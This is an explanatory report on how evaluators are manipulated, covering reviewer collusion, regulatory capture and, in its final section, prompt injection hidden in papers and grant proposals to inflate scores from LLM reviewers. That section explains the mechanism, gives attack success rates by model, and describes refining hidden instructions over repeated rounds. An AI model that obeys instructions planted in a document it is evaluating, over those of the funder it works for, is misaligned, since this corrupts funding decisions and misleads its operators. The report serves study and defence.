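Applicants can game a review by colluding with the reviewers. Large computer science conferences are vulnerable to this because the people who submit papers also review them and can bid for the papers they want to review. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described in *Communications of the ACM* how a group of authors had done this. They told one another which anonymous papers were theirs, hid their connections, bid to review those papers and then praised them. Littman did not identify the people involved, and his account doesn't show how common such collusion is.

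Grant panels have been less exposed to collusion, since most funders choose reviewers themselves. Distributed peer review, which UKRI plans to expand, increases the exposure because applicants review each other's proposals and have a reason to mark down rivals as well as help friends. Assigning proposals at random makes a collusion ring less useful because its members can't count on reviewing each other's work, but in a small competition they sometimes will.

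Journals that let authors suggest reviewers have faced a cruder fraud. The Scientist's *Peer-Review Fraud Scheme Uncovered in China* reports a government investigation that linked 486 authors, to varying degrees, to a scheme for nominating reviewers who were fictitious or paid to write favourable reviews. The science ministry suspended projects, cancelled grants and withdrew promotions. A funder can stop fictitious reviewers fairly easily by checking identities. Real reviewers with an undeclared interest are harder to stop, and even after the Swiss foundation's conflict checks, nominated reviewers gave scores well above those of other reviewers.

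Anonymity protects reviewers only as long as the reviewing software keeps their names hidden. In late November 2025, a fault in OpenReview, the platform many AI conferences use for reviewing, exposed the names of authors, reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, was affected while authors and reviewers were discussing papers. Authors could look up who had reviewed their papers, and reviewers could find out whose papers they had criticised.

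ICLR stopped reviewers from changing their scores, restored the reviews to their state before the discussion and gave the papers new area chairs. This undid any score increase that an author had obtained by pressure or bribery during the discussion, but also those that reviewers had honestly given after reading a good reply. A grant panel that learns of lobbying after its meeting usually has no clean set of scores to restore.

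### Writing what reviewers like

Getting someone else to write a persuasive proposal used to cost money and carry some risk, but an LLM now does much of the same work for almost nothing. NSFC's *国家自然科学基金委有关科研失信案件通报* (2026), another notice of misconduct cases, describes a Beijing researcher who bought a ghostwritten application from a company in 2021. NSFC revoked the grant, recovered the money and barred the researcher for five years, the same length of ban that the lobbyist in Shanghai received.

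Qian, Wang and colleagues at Northwestern University estimated from the text how much AI had contributed to confidential grant proposals that two large universities submitted to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) from 2021 to 2025, including the unsuccessful ones. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) reports that proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to win NIH funding than those with low use, a large difference at an agency that rejects most applicants. Funded NIH projects with high AI use also led to about 5% more papers, but not to more highly cited ones. At NSF, there was no significant difference in funding or publications, even when the researchers looked only at biomedical proposals.

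Proposals with more AI involvement more closely resembled work that the agencies had recently funded. This held even between proposals by the same scientist, so it isn't just that cautious people use AI more. The link between AI use and funding is still only an association. Scientists may use AI for the proposals that matter most, or for those with solid preliminary results that are easy to write up. Qian said in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* that the team could only speculate about why NIH's reviewers might prefer the AI-assisted proposals. One possibility Qian gave is that reviewers reward incremental, executable projects and that AI helps applicants fit that template.

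If so, it isn't clear that anyone has manipulated the panel. Applicants manipulate reviewers if they use AI to make a risky project sound safe, but not if they use it to propose a safer project, which the reviewers may have judged correctly by their own standards. The data don't distinguish these cases, because nobody changed the wording of the proposals while holding their substance fixed. Experimenters routinely do this when they test AI reviewers.

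In the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships for early-career researchers, polished writing may already have made the scores less useful. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that about 5% of proposals now fall below the programme's 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. They argue that, because of AI, a proposal's form no longer reflects its scientific substance. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but applications also rose by 142% between 2022 and 2025, and the new applicants may differ from earlier ones. In an analysis reported by Times Higher Education, Rees and Wilsdon write that it isn't yet possible to pinpoint how much of the change is due to AI.

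Whatever the cause, compressed scores make other kinds of manipulation more effective. When most proposals score between 85 and 95, a friendly reviewer who adds three points moves an applicant past many more competitors than when scores run from 50 to 95. Since 2025, NIH has tried to deal with the cause by making applications substantially developed by AI ineligible. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans "impossible to enforce" and would rather funders put less weight on the written proposal and more on the researchers' record. That would reduce the value of polish, but it would also favour well-known researchers, who are the most likely to have friends on the panel.

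### How disagreement limits manipulation and hides it

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) found even less agreement than the British data showed. In a close imitation of the NIH process, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications, and their ratings of the same application were no more alike than their ratings of different ones. The applications were all fairly strong, so there were smaller differences in quality for reviewers to agree on. Reviewers would presumably be better at telling a strong proposal from a hopeless one, but most funding decisions are between proposals like those 25.

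This unpredictability limits how much a manipulator can gain from one friendly reviewer. Suppose three people review a proposal, and one of them adds 0.49 points on a six-point scale, as the nominated Swiss reviewers did. The average score rises by 0.16. If average scores vary as much as they did in the British engineering call, where the standard deviation was 0.82, and the funder supports the top fifth of proposals, the applicant's chance rises from 20% to about 26%, at the risk of a five-year ban. Influencing all three reviewers would raise the chance to about 40%, but the applicant would have to approach three people, any of whom might report it. Disagreement among reviewers also makes a proposal harder to tailor, since a phrase that one reviewer likes may irritate another.

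In the experiments described in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, 369 evaluators scored research projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. Because the experimenters varied the scores that evaluators saw, this finding is causal. It suggests that when panel members discuss their scores, a rival who wants to block a proposal has more influence than a friend who wants to save it, which is worrying for any panel that includes competitors.

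The same disagreement makes manipulation very hard to detect. A reviewer who gives a friend's weak proposal a high mark looks much like a reviewer with unusual taste. Suppose a reviewer always scores friends half a standard deviation too high, and the funder compares those scores with a second reviewer's scores for the same proposals. If honest reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, as in the British data, the funder would need almost 50 of the friends' proposals to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias with the usual statistical test. Few reviewers handle that many applications from friends in a career.

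Researchers can find favouritism in thousands of pooled decisions, as Li and the Swiss study did, without being able to identify any one reviewer who showed it. In the years Li studied, NIH also destroyed individual reviewers' scores after each meeting and kept only the final score. Reviewers who get caught have usually been reported or have left incriminating messages, and their scores alone would rarely have exposed them.

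## How are regulators, inspectors and lawmakers captured?

A firm that lobbies a regulator often has more to gain than an applicant who lobbies a grant panel, because the applicant usually wants one award, while the firm may want a rule that pays off every year. The firm also has more time to build relationships, since it will deal with the same agency for decades. Economists explained long ago why this should lead to capture, but it is much harder to prove that a particular agency has been captured. A few studies have measured how strongly decisions are associated with jobs, fees or donations.

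### Stigler's theory

The best-known theory comes from the Chicago economist Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and benefit from it. Only a government can lawfully force people to pay or forbid them to trade, and an industry can use that power to get cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought industries would mostly prefer barriers to competition over cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His main example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

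Voters put up with this because the gains are concentrated and the costs are dispersed, which leads the industry to organise but not the public. Spread over the roughly 207 million Americans of 1971, $5 billion comes to about $24 each. Hardly anyone would spend an evening studying oil quotas to save $24, and people can't vote on the quotas themselves, only for a representative who decides hundreds of matters. If the representative refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten have good reason to back an opponent, while most of the people who would have paid for the favours never notice.

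Politicians then supply the regulation because parties need votes and resources, and an organised industry can deliver both. It can contribute to campaigns, raise funds or employ party workers. Stigler suspected that so many politicians are lawyers because a company can hire a congressman's law firm but would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor. Industries can find it hard to organise because each firm would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. He therefore expected industries with a few large firms to do best, though he admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave.

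Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. He expected tighter limits in states where the average rail journey was short, because railways had most to lose on short hauls, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks. The data fitted these predictions, and these factors, together with road quality, accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. His other test, on which occupations obtained licensing laws and when, gave the theory weaker support, as more than half of the effects he estimated were not statistically significant.

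He also treated higher education as an industry that was skilful at getting public money. But the leading universities had found no way to keep other claimants away from research funds, and he predicted that their share would shrink.

### What would prove capture

Stigler inferred a law's purpose from its results, writing in a later note that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for a winner will always find one. They want anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest requires, in terms that someone else could show to be wrong, and to give evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. They also want evidence that the industry intended this change and did enough to cause a good part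 of it.

Many well-known cases fail on the last point. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways, because the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come round to the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured, but it contains only a prediction and no evidence of what the commission went on to do. A century later, the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they complied with them, and concluded that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Perhaps they did, but they may also have given up because federal rules are hard to change, or because the public liked this one. Carpenter and Moss think the strongest American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board,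 which let in no new major airlines between its creation in 1938 and 1971, but they find the proof of the airlines' intent incomplete.

They accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases. They worry that people who diagnose capture tend to go straight to recommending that the regulator be abolished. Under what they call weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulator than without it, so abolition would be a mistake. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or an entirely new system. In "corrosive" capture, the industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced, so abolishing the rules would complete what the industry started.

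A funder designing a grant process needs less proof. If the prospect of a job shifts an evaluator's decisions by ten percentage points, the funder has a problem whether or not anyone planned it. The test still helps identify what a study has measured, as a recent study of the AI industry illustrates.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were violating or stretching existing laws and shaping public debate, and the most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. These frequencies depend heavily on the choice of articles. The researchers took 25 from a collection built up through their own reading about capture, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the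 first set and 3% of the second. Classifying the articles was also difficult. Two people read each one independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

Birhane and colleagues' list includes "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", which a company can do without changing any rule. They say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, although they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Most of the 249 instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's test, because a report of a tactic doesn't show that policy changed, so they are better read as leads to investigate.

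### Jobs, fees and donations

Patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide alone, in large numbers and on the record, which makes them unusually easy to study. Many are recent graduates who leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. Examiners also know which law firm filed each application, because the cover sheet on each letter prominently shows the examiner's name and the firm's, but not the inventor's employer.

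Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who judged them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. On average, examiners granted 63% of applications. For the firm that would eventually hire them, the rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher, which the 2024 revision gives as 12.6% to 17.6% more patents. The lower figure compares how the same examiner treated different firms and adjusts for each firm's usual success rate, so the gap isn't explained by lenient examiners getting hired or by good law firms doing the hiring. Applications go to examiners more or less at random within a technical field, so examiners couldn't pick out their favourite firms' easy cases.

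Tabakovic and Wollmann give several pieces of evidence against the idea that examiners simply liked certain firms, and for that reason both approved their applications and went to work for them. Examiners were also more generous to firms they never joined if those firms were in the same postcode as their eventual employer. The approval rate was still about 5 points higher when every application from the eventual employer was left out. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring, and three times as many examiners found private jobs in a boom year such as 2005 as in 2009. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office did not favour firms near theirs.

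The extra patents seem to have been worse, since those that examiners granted to their future employers drew 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. So there is good evidence of a shift and some evidence that it harmed the public, but no sign that the law firms set out to cause it. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that no deal was necessary, because a tacit understanding or ordinary politeness towards a possible employer would produce the same numbers. A law firm that hires former examiners anyway can therefore get better treatment from current ones at no extra cost.

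On this evidence, Tabakovic and Wollmann don't recommend banning examiners from joining these firms for a few years. A ban could discourage talented people from becoming examiners, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. The pattern also doesn't hold at every agency. They cite research on bank examiners that found no capture, and a study in which law firms defending clients against the US financial regulator preferred to hire its harsher prosecutors. Examiners who later became patent practitioners handled only 7% of the applications, and their future employers filed only some of those.

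Current payments are more common among outside experts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of scientists to vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug, but makes the final decision itself. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at meetings from 1997 to 2011.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with a member with no ties |
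|---|---|
| Only to the company sponsoring the drug | 1.49 times |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times (not statistically significant) |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone | 4.97 times |

If a member with no ties had an even chance of voting for the drug, odds 1.49 times as high would raise that chance to 60%, and odds 4.97 times as high would raise it to 83%. The gap between 1.49 and 1.16 is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that money from rivals cancels out. The advisory-board result is much larger, but the fee may not have bought the vote, because companies naturally invite scientists who already think well of their products. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a later review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence that members' ties affect their votes. The evidence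 was consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying in favour.

The FDA does screen its members. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the FDA invited about 29 members to each of 17 meetings on opioids between 2018 and 2025. Out of roughly 490 invitations, members had to stand aside 15 times. Outsiders can't easily judge whether 15 was enough, because the FDA still hasn't finalised guidance on how it decides these cases, more than 13 years after a law required it.

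Screening also works best on money that goes directly to the member. FDA committees include representatives of patients and consumers, who rarely take company money but often help run charities that do. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that 38% of 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022 included a representative active in a group with drug-company funding. At 11% of meetings, the funders included the company whose drug was under review. Nobody has yet shown whether these ties changed any votes.

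*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a study of American federal rule-making from 2003 to 2016, came closer to showing what such donations buy. Agencies publish draft rules and invite comments, and officials often rely on companies and non-profits to correct each other's bias. The researchers matched these comments to grants from companies' charitable foundations. Soon after receiving a grant, a non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor, and its comments were closer in content to the donor's than other non-profits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more like the company's own submission.

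A company's grant to a charity would mislead an official who counts the charity as an independent voice, even if the charity already agreed with the company and the money only helped it speak up. The donation is legal, tax-exempt and hard to trace, so the official has little chance of discounting the charity's comment properly.

### When politicians hand out the money

Stigler thought that universities could not keep rivals away from research funds. An earmark does keep rivals away, because Congress assigns the money to a named recipient without competition or peer review. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) estimates how much universities received for each dollar they spent lobbying for earmarks.

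| University's representation in Congress | Earmarks per dollar of lobbying |
|---|---|
| No member on either appropriations committee | About zero |
| Its senator sits on the Senate committee | $11 to $17 |
| Its representative sits on the House committee | $20 to $36 |

The estimates suggest that universities were paying more for access to power than for the chance to explain their science. Lobbying can be honest persuasion, if it tells a legislator something true about a good project. But it had almost no return for universities without a member on the right committee, and they presumably had good projects too. The estimates are averages for the universities that lobbied, so an extra dollar of lobbying might have brought in much less. Oddly, most universities with a member on one of these committees didn't lobby at all.

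A 2026 US proposal would bring politics into competitive grants as well, by giving political appointees the final say. The argument for this appears in an executive order President Trump signed in August 2025, which told agencies to treat peer reviewers' recommendations as advisory only. According to the order, agencies had paid for projects contrary to the national interest, and applicants who could afford expert help had an advantage. It also said that grants should go to a broad range of recipients rather than a select group of "repeat players". On this view, the review panels are captured, and appointees answer to a president whom voters can remove. Economists have measured favouritism among scientists, which gives the complaint some support.

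Opponents reply that appointees lack the knowledge to judge proposals and will reward political loyalty. When Trump signed the order, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned that appointees could stand between patients and clinical trials.

Both sides say they are protecting the public interest, so an outside measure of it is useful. Carpenter has suggested using the purposes that Congress wrote into law. By that measure, an appointee who moves money back towards those purposes is correcting a panel, and one who moves it towards an ally is capturing it. The proposal would permit either. It would also let an applicant who now needs the support of several anonymous scientists concentrate on one official whose name is public and whose party needs votes and donations. That official would be less useful to a lobbyist if appointees could only block awards. If they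 could also grant them, the returns on earmarks are a reason to side with the opponents.

### The Gujarat trial

Researchers and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat ran a randomised trial to test whether they could reduce influence, which the studies so far had only observed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which highly polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

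None of the system's formal safeguards seems to have worked. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and barely read them.

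The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system that ran for two years.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agreed | 45,000 rupees; in year two, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
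| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a plant that barely complies attracts less attention than one that reports very low pollution. Under the new system, such false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

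Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The same auditors slanted their reports for clients who had hired them and reported fairly accurately on plants assigned to them at random, so the problem was not simply that the ordinary system attracted dishonest people.

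The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. That makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants could no longer count on an auditor to hide their pollution.

Duflo and colleagues made all these changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most, though they have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They argue that each change depends on the others. Higher pay alone would leave auditors free to take money on the side. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain good for business even with some checking. Random assignment without a decent fee would produce honest auditors who couldn't afford to take the samples. The trial also lasted only two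 years, and given longer, plants might have found ways to befriend or bribe auditors they hadn't chosen.

Grant funders can copy only part of this. Most already choose their own reviewers, and Swiss evidence suggests they are right to, because reviewers nominated by applicants gave inflated scores. But the Gujarat engineers could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure its emissions, whereas a funder can check a reviewer only by asking another one, and two honest reviewers often disagree.

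## How well do hidden instructions work against AI evaluators?

An applicant can ask an AI evaluator for a favour in the application itself, using text that people reading the page won't notice. This is the usual form of prompt injection. An applicant who wants a favour from a human reviewer has to identify and contact the reviewer, and hope that nobody reports it. Published success rates for prompt injection range from almost zero to 100%, depending mostly on which model the researchers attacked, how hard they tried and what they counted as success.

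### Why it is possible

A funder that uses an LLM gives it instructions to score an application against certain criteria, followed by the application itself. The model receives both as one sequence of text and predicts what should come next. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on hidden instructions in peer review, cites earlier research which found that many services join their own instructions, the user's request and the document into one text. A sentence in the application that reads like an instruction can therefore affect the output much as the funder's instructions do.

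AI companies mark where each part of a model's input begins and train the model to give priority to instructions from whoever runs the system. But that priority is only a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for text that overrides it. Database engineers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, but LLMs have no equally reliable way to keep instructions and data apart.

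*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types into the model's prompt, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in something the model will read. Applicants can't type into a funder's system, so they would use indirect injection.

### The 2025 preprints and the rules that followed

The practice became widely known through Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (2025), which found hidden requests for good reviews in 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Ten days later, Nature reported 18 such preprints, all related to computer science, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) recounts that, when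 challenged, one author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the hidden text as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were obeying the rules.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) treats hidden instructions to LLM reviewers as misconduct, even though it had forbidden its 2025 reviewers to write reviews with LLMs, so the instructions should have had no effect. Its *Publication Ethics* compares this to offering a bribe, which is misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take one. The organisers searched the submissions after making their decisions and found hidden instructions in a handful of accepted papers. They reported the authors but let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away.

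The rules for 2026 were tougher. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the organisers may reject every paper by an author who attempts prompt injection, even if the co-authors did not know, and may share offenders' names with other conferences and journals. ICLR treats a hidden request that produces a good review as collusion, and holds responsible both the author and the reviewer who used the LLM.

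The search found only eighteen preprints, but it would have missed any paper whose author removed the hidden text before posting it publicly. Outsiders can't run the same search on grant proposals, which are confidential.

At a conference, hidden instructions also depend on a reviewer using AI. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a randomised comparison at ICML 2026 in which 22.5% of reviewers who were banned from using LLMs reported using one anyway. At that rate, a paper with three reviewers has about an even chance that at least one uses an LLM, though some may use it only for help with their English. If a funder runs every application through an LLM, the hidden text is certain to reach one.

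### Three studies and why they disagree

A team at the Wharton School ran about 40,000 grading trials. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had each model grade the same papers with and without a hidden instruction, ten times over. Li and colleagues compared LLM reviews of conference papers before and after a prompt injection. In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran 5,600 experiments on chatbots that a busy reviewer might use.

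| | Wanjura and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Torrielli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Three frontier models and the older GPT-4o mini | 12 models, reached directly | ChatGPT and Gemini as chat products |
| Documents | 72 student papers and 72 professional ones | 898 AI conference papers | AI conference papers from before November 2022 |
| Attack | Simple instructions, short and long | One simple instruction | Several strategies |
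| Measure | Average change in score | Share of papers first scored below 8 out of 10 that reached 8 | Share of cases in which the chatbot followed the instruction |
| Result | Up 2.6 percentage points on frontier models, nearly 20 on GPT-4o mini | About two thirds with Gemini-3-Flash, under 2% with GPT-5.4 | 78% for ChatGPT, 86% for Gemini |

Li and colleagues give an overall rate of 71% for Gemini-3-Flash in their text, but the rates they give for the three sets of papers are 63%, 65% and 69%, so the overall rate must be lower.

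These results are closer than they look because the studies measured different things. An average rise of 2.6 percentage points is 0.26 points on Wanjura and colleagues' ten-point scale. That could mean that about one trial in eight gained two points and the rest gained nothing. Li and colleagues would count only the trials that crossed the threshold, while Torrielli and colleagues might count every trial in which the model followed the hidden instruction.

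Wanjura and colleagues call their frontier result negligible for most grading, which is probably true for a student essay. Funders have more reason to worry because LLM scores for grant proposals are close together. On the British study's six-point scale, the same shift would be about 0.13 points, enough to lift an average proposal above about two thirds of the field in Gemma's ranking of one engineering call. The effect also varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely moved, while some versions of the attack raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores for the longer papers by more than 10 percentage points.

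Counting only the scores that reach 8 can also exaggerate the gap between the two models. Gemini-3-Flash gave most papers 8 or more before any attack, so the papers it scored below 8 were probably closer to 8 than GPT-5.4's were. On the scale ICLR used, a paper with a 6 needs to rise only one step to reach 8. But this can't explain most of the gap. The attack raised about 74% of Gemini-3-Flash's scores below 8 by any amount, compared with at most 13% of GPT-5.4's. These figures may be slightly too high, since some scores might have risen on a second run without the attack.

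Keuper (2025) found that simple injections produced acceptance rates of up to 100% in about 1,000 LLM reviews of ICLR papers. But many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without any injection, so an attack could raise their acceptance rates by less than five percentage points. Such models would be unsuitable for a funder even if nobody attacked them.

Models differ in how well they resist hidden instructions, and newer ones aren't always safer. OpenAI's models became much more resistant between GPT-4o mini (2024) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026), but Google's smaller models hardly improved. The attack raised 65% to 71% of low-scored papers to 8 or more with Gemini-2.5-Flash (June 2025), and 63% to 71% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (May 2026). Small models aren't always vulnerable, since Claude Haiku 4.5 let through at most 8% of these papers.

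The success rate also depended on the documents. With GPT-4o mini, the same instruction worked on more than 90% of the low-scored papers from the two older conferences but on only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. Funders should therefore test a model on their own past proposals before relying on a success rate measured on other documents.

Torrielli and colleagues may have found high rates partly because they used chat products. A chat service adds the company's instructions and extracts text from files in its own way, and the company can change these or the model without notice. A funder that connects directly to a model can fix the version, write strict scoring instructions and control the text extraction. The Wharton results are therefore a better guide to what a careful funder might experience, while Torrielli and colleagues' results better reflect what happens when a reviewer quietly uploads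 a proposal to a chatbot.

### What simple attacks leave out

Neither the Wharton team nor Li and colleagues adapted their instructions to the model's responses. A low success rate in such a test shows that the model resists instructions from applicants who make little effort, but a determined applicant could try an instruction on a similar model, read the review and revise the instruction.

In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated this process. For 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, they had one LLM rewrite the hidden instruction up to three times, each time using the review the previous version had produced.

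| Average score out of 10 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
| Best fixed instruction | 8.94 | 9.86 | 6.97 |
| Best refined instruction | 9.84 | 10.00 | 6.99 |

Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12. With refined instructions, DeepSeek-Chat gave essentially every paper full marks, regardless of its human score. GPT-5 was harder to manipulate, and refinement raised its scores hardly more than the best fixed instruction did. The figures for refined attacks somewhat overstate their effectiveness, because Zhou and colleagues recorded the highest score from any round, and the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. They also found that an instruction refined against one model could work on another, so a funder gets only limited protection from keeping its choice of model secret.

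How a hidden instruction is written can matter even without repeated attempts. When Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers, general requests for a good review had only minor effects, but instructions aimed at specific parts of the review changed its ratings and the weaknesses it listed.

Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly immune in the Wharton study, but that test was simple. In a benchmark of very strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed. The actual 63% suggests that the model resists some attacks however often the attacker tries and gives way fairly easily to others. An applicant usually gets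 one submission per round, but someone with access to the same model can test many attacks in private and submit one that worked, so the success rates for repeated attempts matter too.

### Newer models

Models released since the middle of 2026 do considerably better on such benchmarks. The Decoder reports that on a Gray Swan test of indirect injection, attackers succeeded after 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Anthropic's Opus 5 and 2.8% against its Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the safety report for the next release, notes a further improvement. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of 0.05% when an automated attacker addressed the model directly, but 3.77% when the attack came through tools or outside content. The higher figure is more relevant here because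 a proposal is outside content.

These benchmarks mostly test AI agents, which browse websites, run code or operate software, and they count an attack as successful if the agent does something it shouldn't. Results vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that when it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded one time in six, and attackers given 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time.

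Scoring a document is a more restricted task than operating a computer because the model doesn't need access to passwords or payments. That limits the harm an attack can do, but also makes a successful attack harder to spot. An agent that emails a password to a stranger has clearly gone wrong, but an evaluator that gives a proposal 9 out of 10 might have done so without any hidden instruction.

The closest recent test of scoring, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), is more encouraging. LLM judges were told to ignore any claims about grading, and they largely did. Injections often made them more accurate. One kind raised the accuracy of Anthropic's small Haiku model from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because the model treated the injected text as evidence against the answer containing it. However, the researchers made these attacks by altering ordinary benchmark questions and did not adapt them to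 the judges.

Complete review systems may still be easier to manipulate than the best models inside them. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted manipulative text in 50 rejected papers and gave them to four automated reviewers, all of which were strongly influenced. Their own system had the smallest average rise in scores, 0.26 points out of 10, but only because falls in some scores offset sharp rises in others. It detected the text in eight of the 50 papers and usually treated it as a serious ethical violation.

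### Defences and their limits

Choosing a resistant model is the easiest defence, and by Li and colleagues' figures it can cut the attack's success rate from about two thirds to under 2%. Confidentiality rules may prevent funders from doing this. UKRI's requirement that models run offline, for example, excludes the commercial systems that have resisted best. The open-weight models that Li and colleagues tested did much worse than GPT-5.4. With the largest, Qwen3-235B, the attack raised between 26% and 46% of low-scored papers to 8 or more. Funders that keep proposals on their own computers will therefore depend more on other defences.

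One of these is to compare the text that software extracts from a file with the text visible on the page. *ChatGPT* describes a tool called PhantomLint that reads the visible text by running optical character recognition on an image of each page. If the two versions differ, it passes the hidden part to a second program that looks for instructions. Recognition errors can cause false alarms, and checking thousands of long documents is expensive. A funder with a few hundred applications should be able to afford this more easily, especially if it can pay someone to review the mismatches.

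Teo and colleagues think their system caught some attacks because its model received each page as an image as well as text. A funder could give the model only the text recognised from the image, which would remove anything a person can't see. This might introduce errors into formulas and tables. It also wouldn't stop visible manipulation. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) finds that authors can game AI review by changing only how a paper visibly presents its work.

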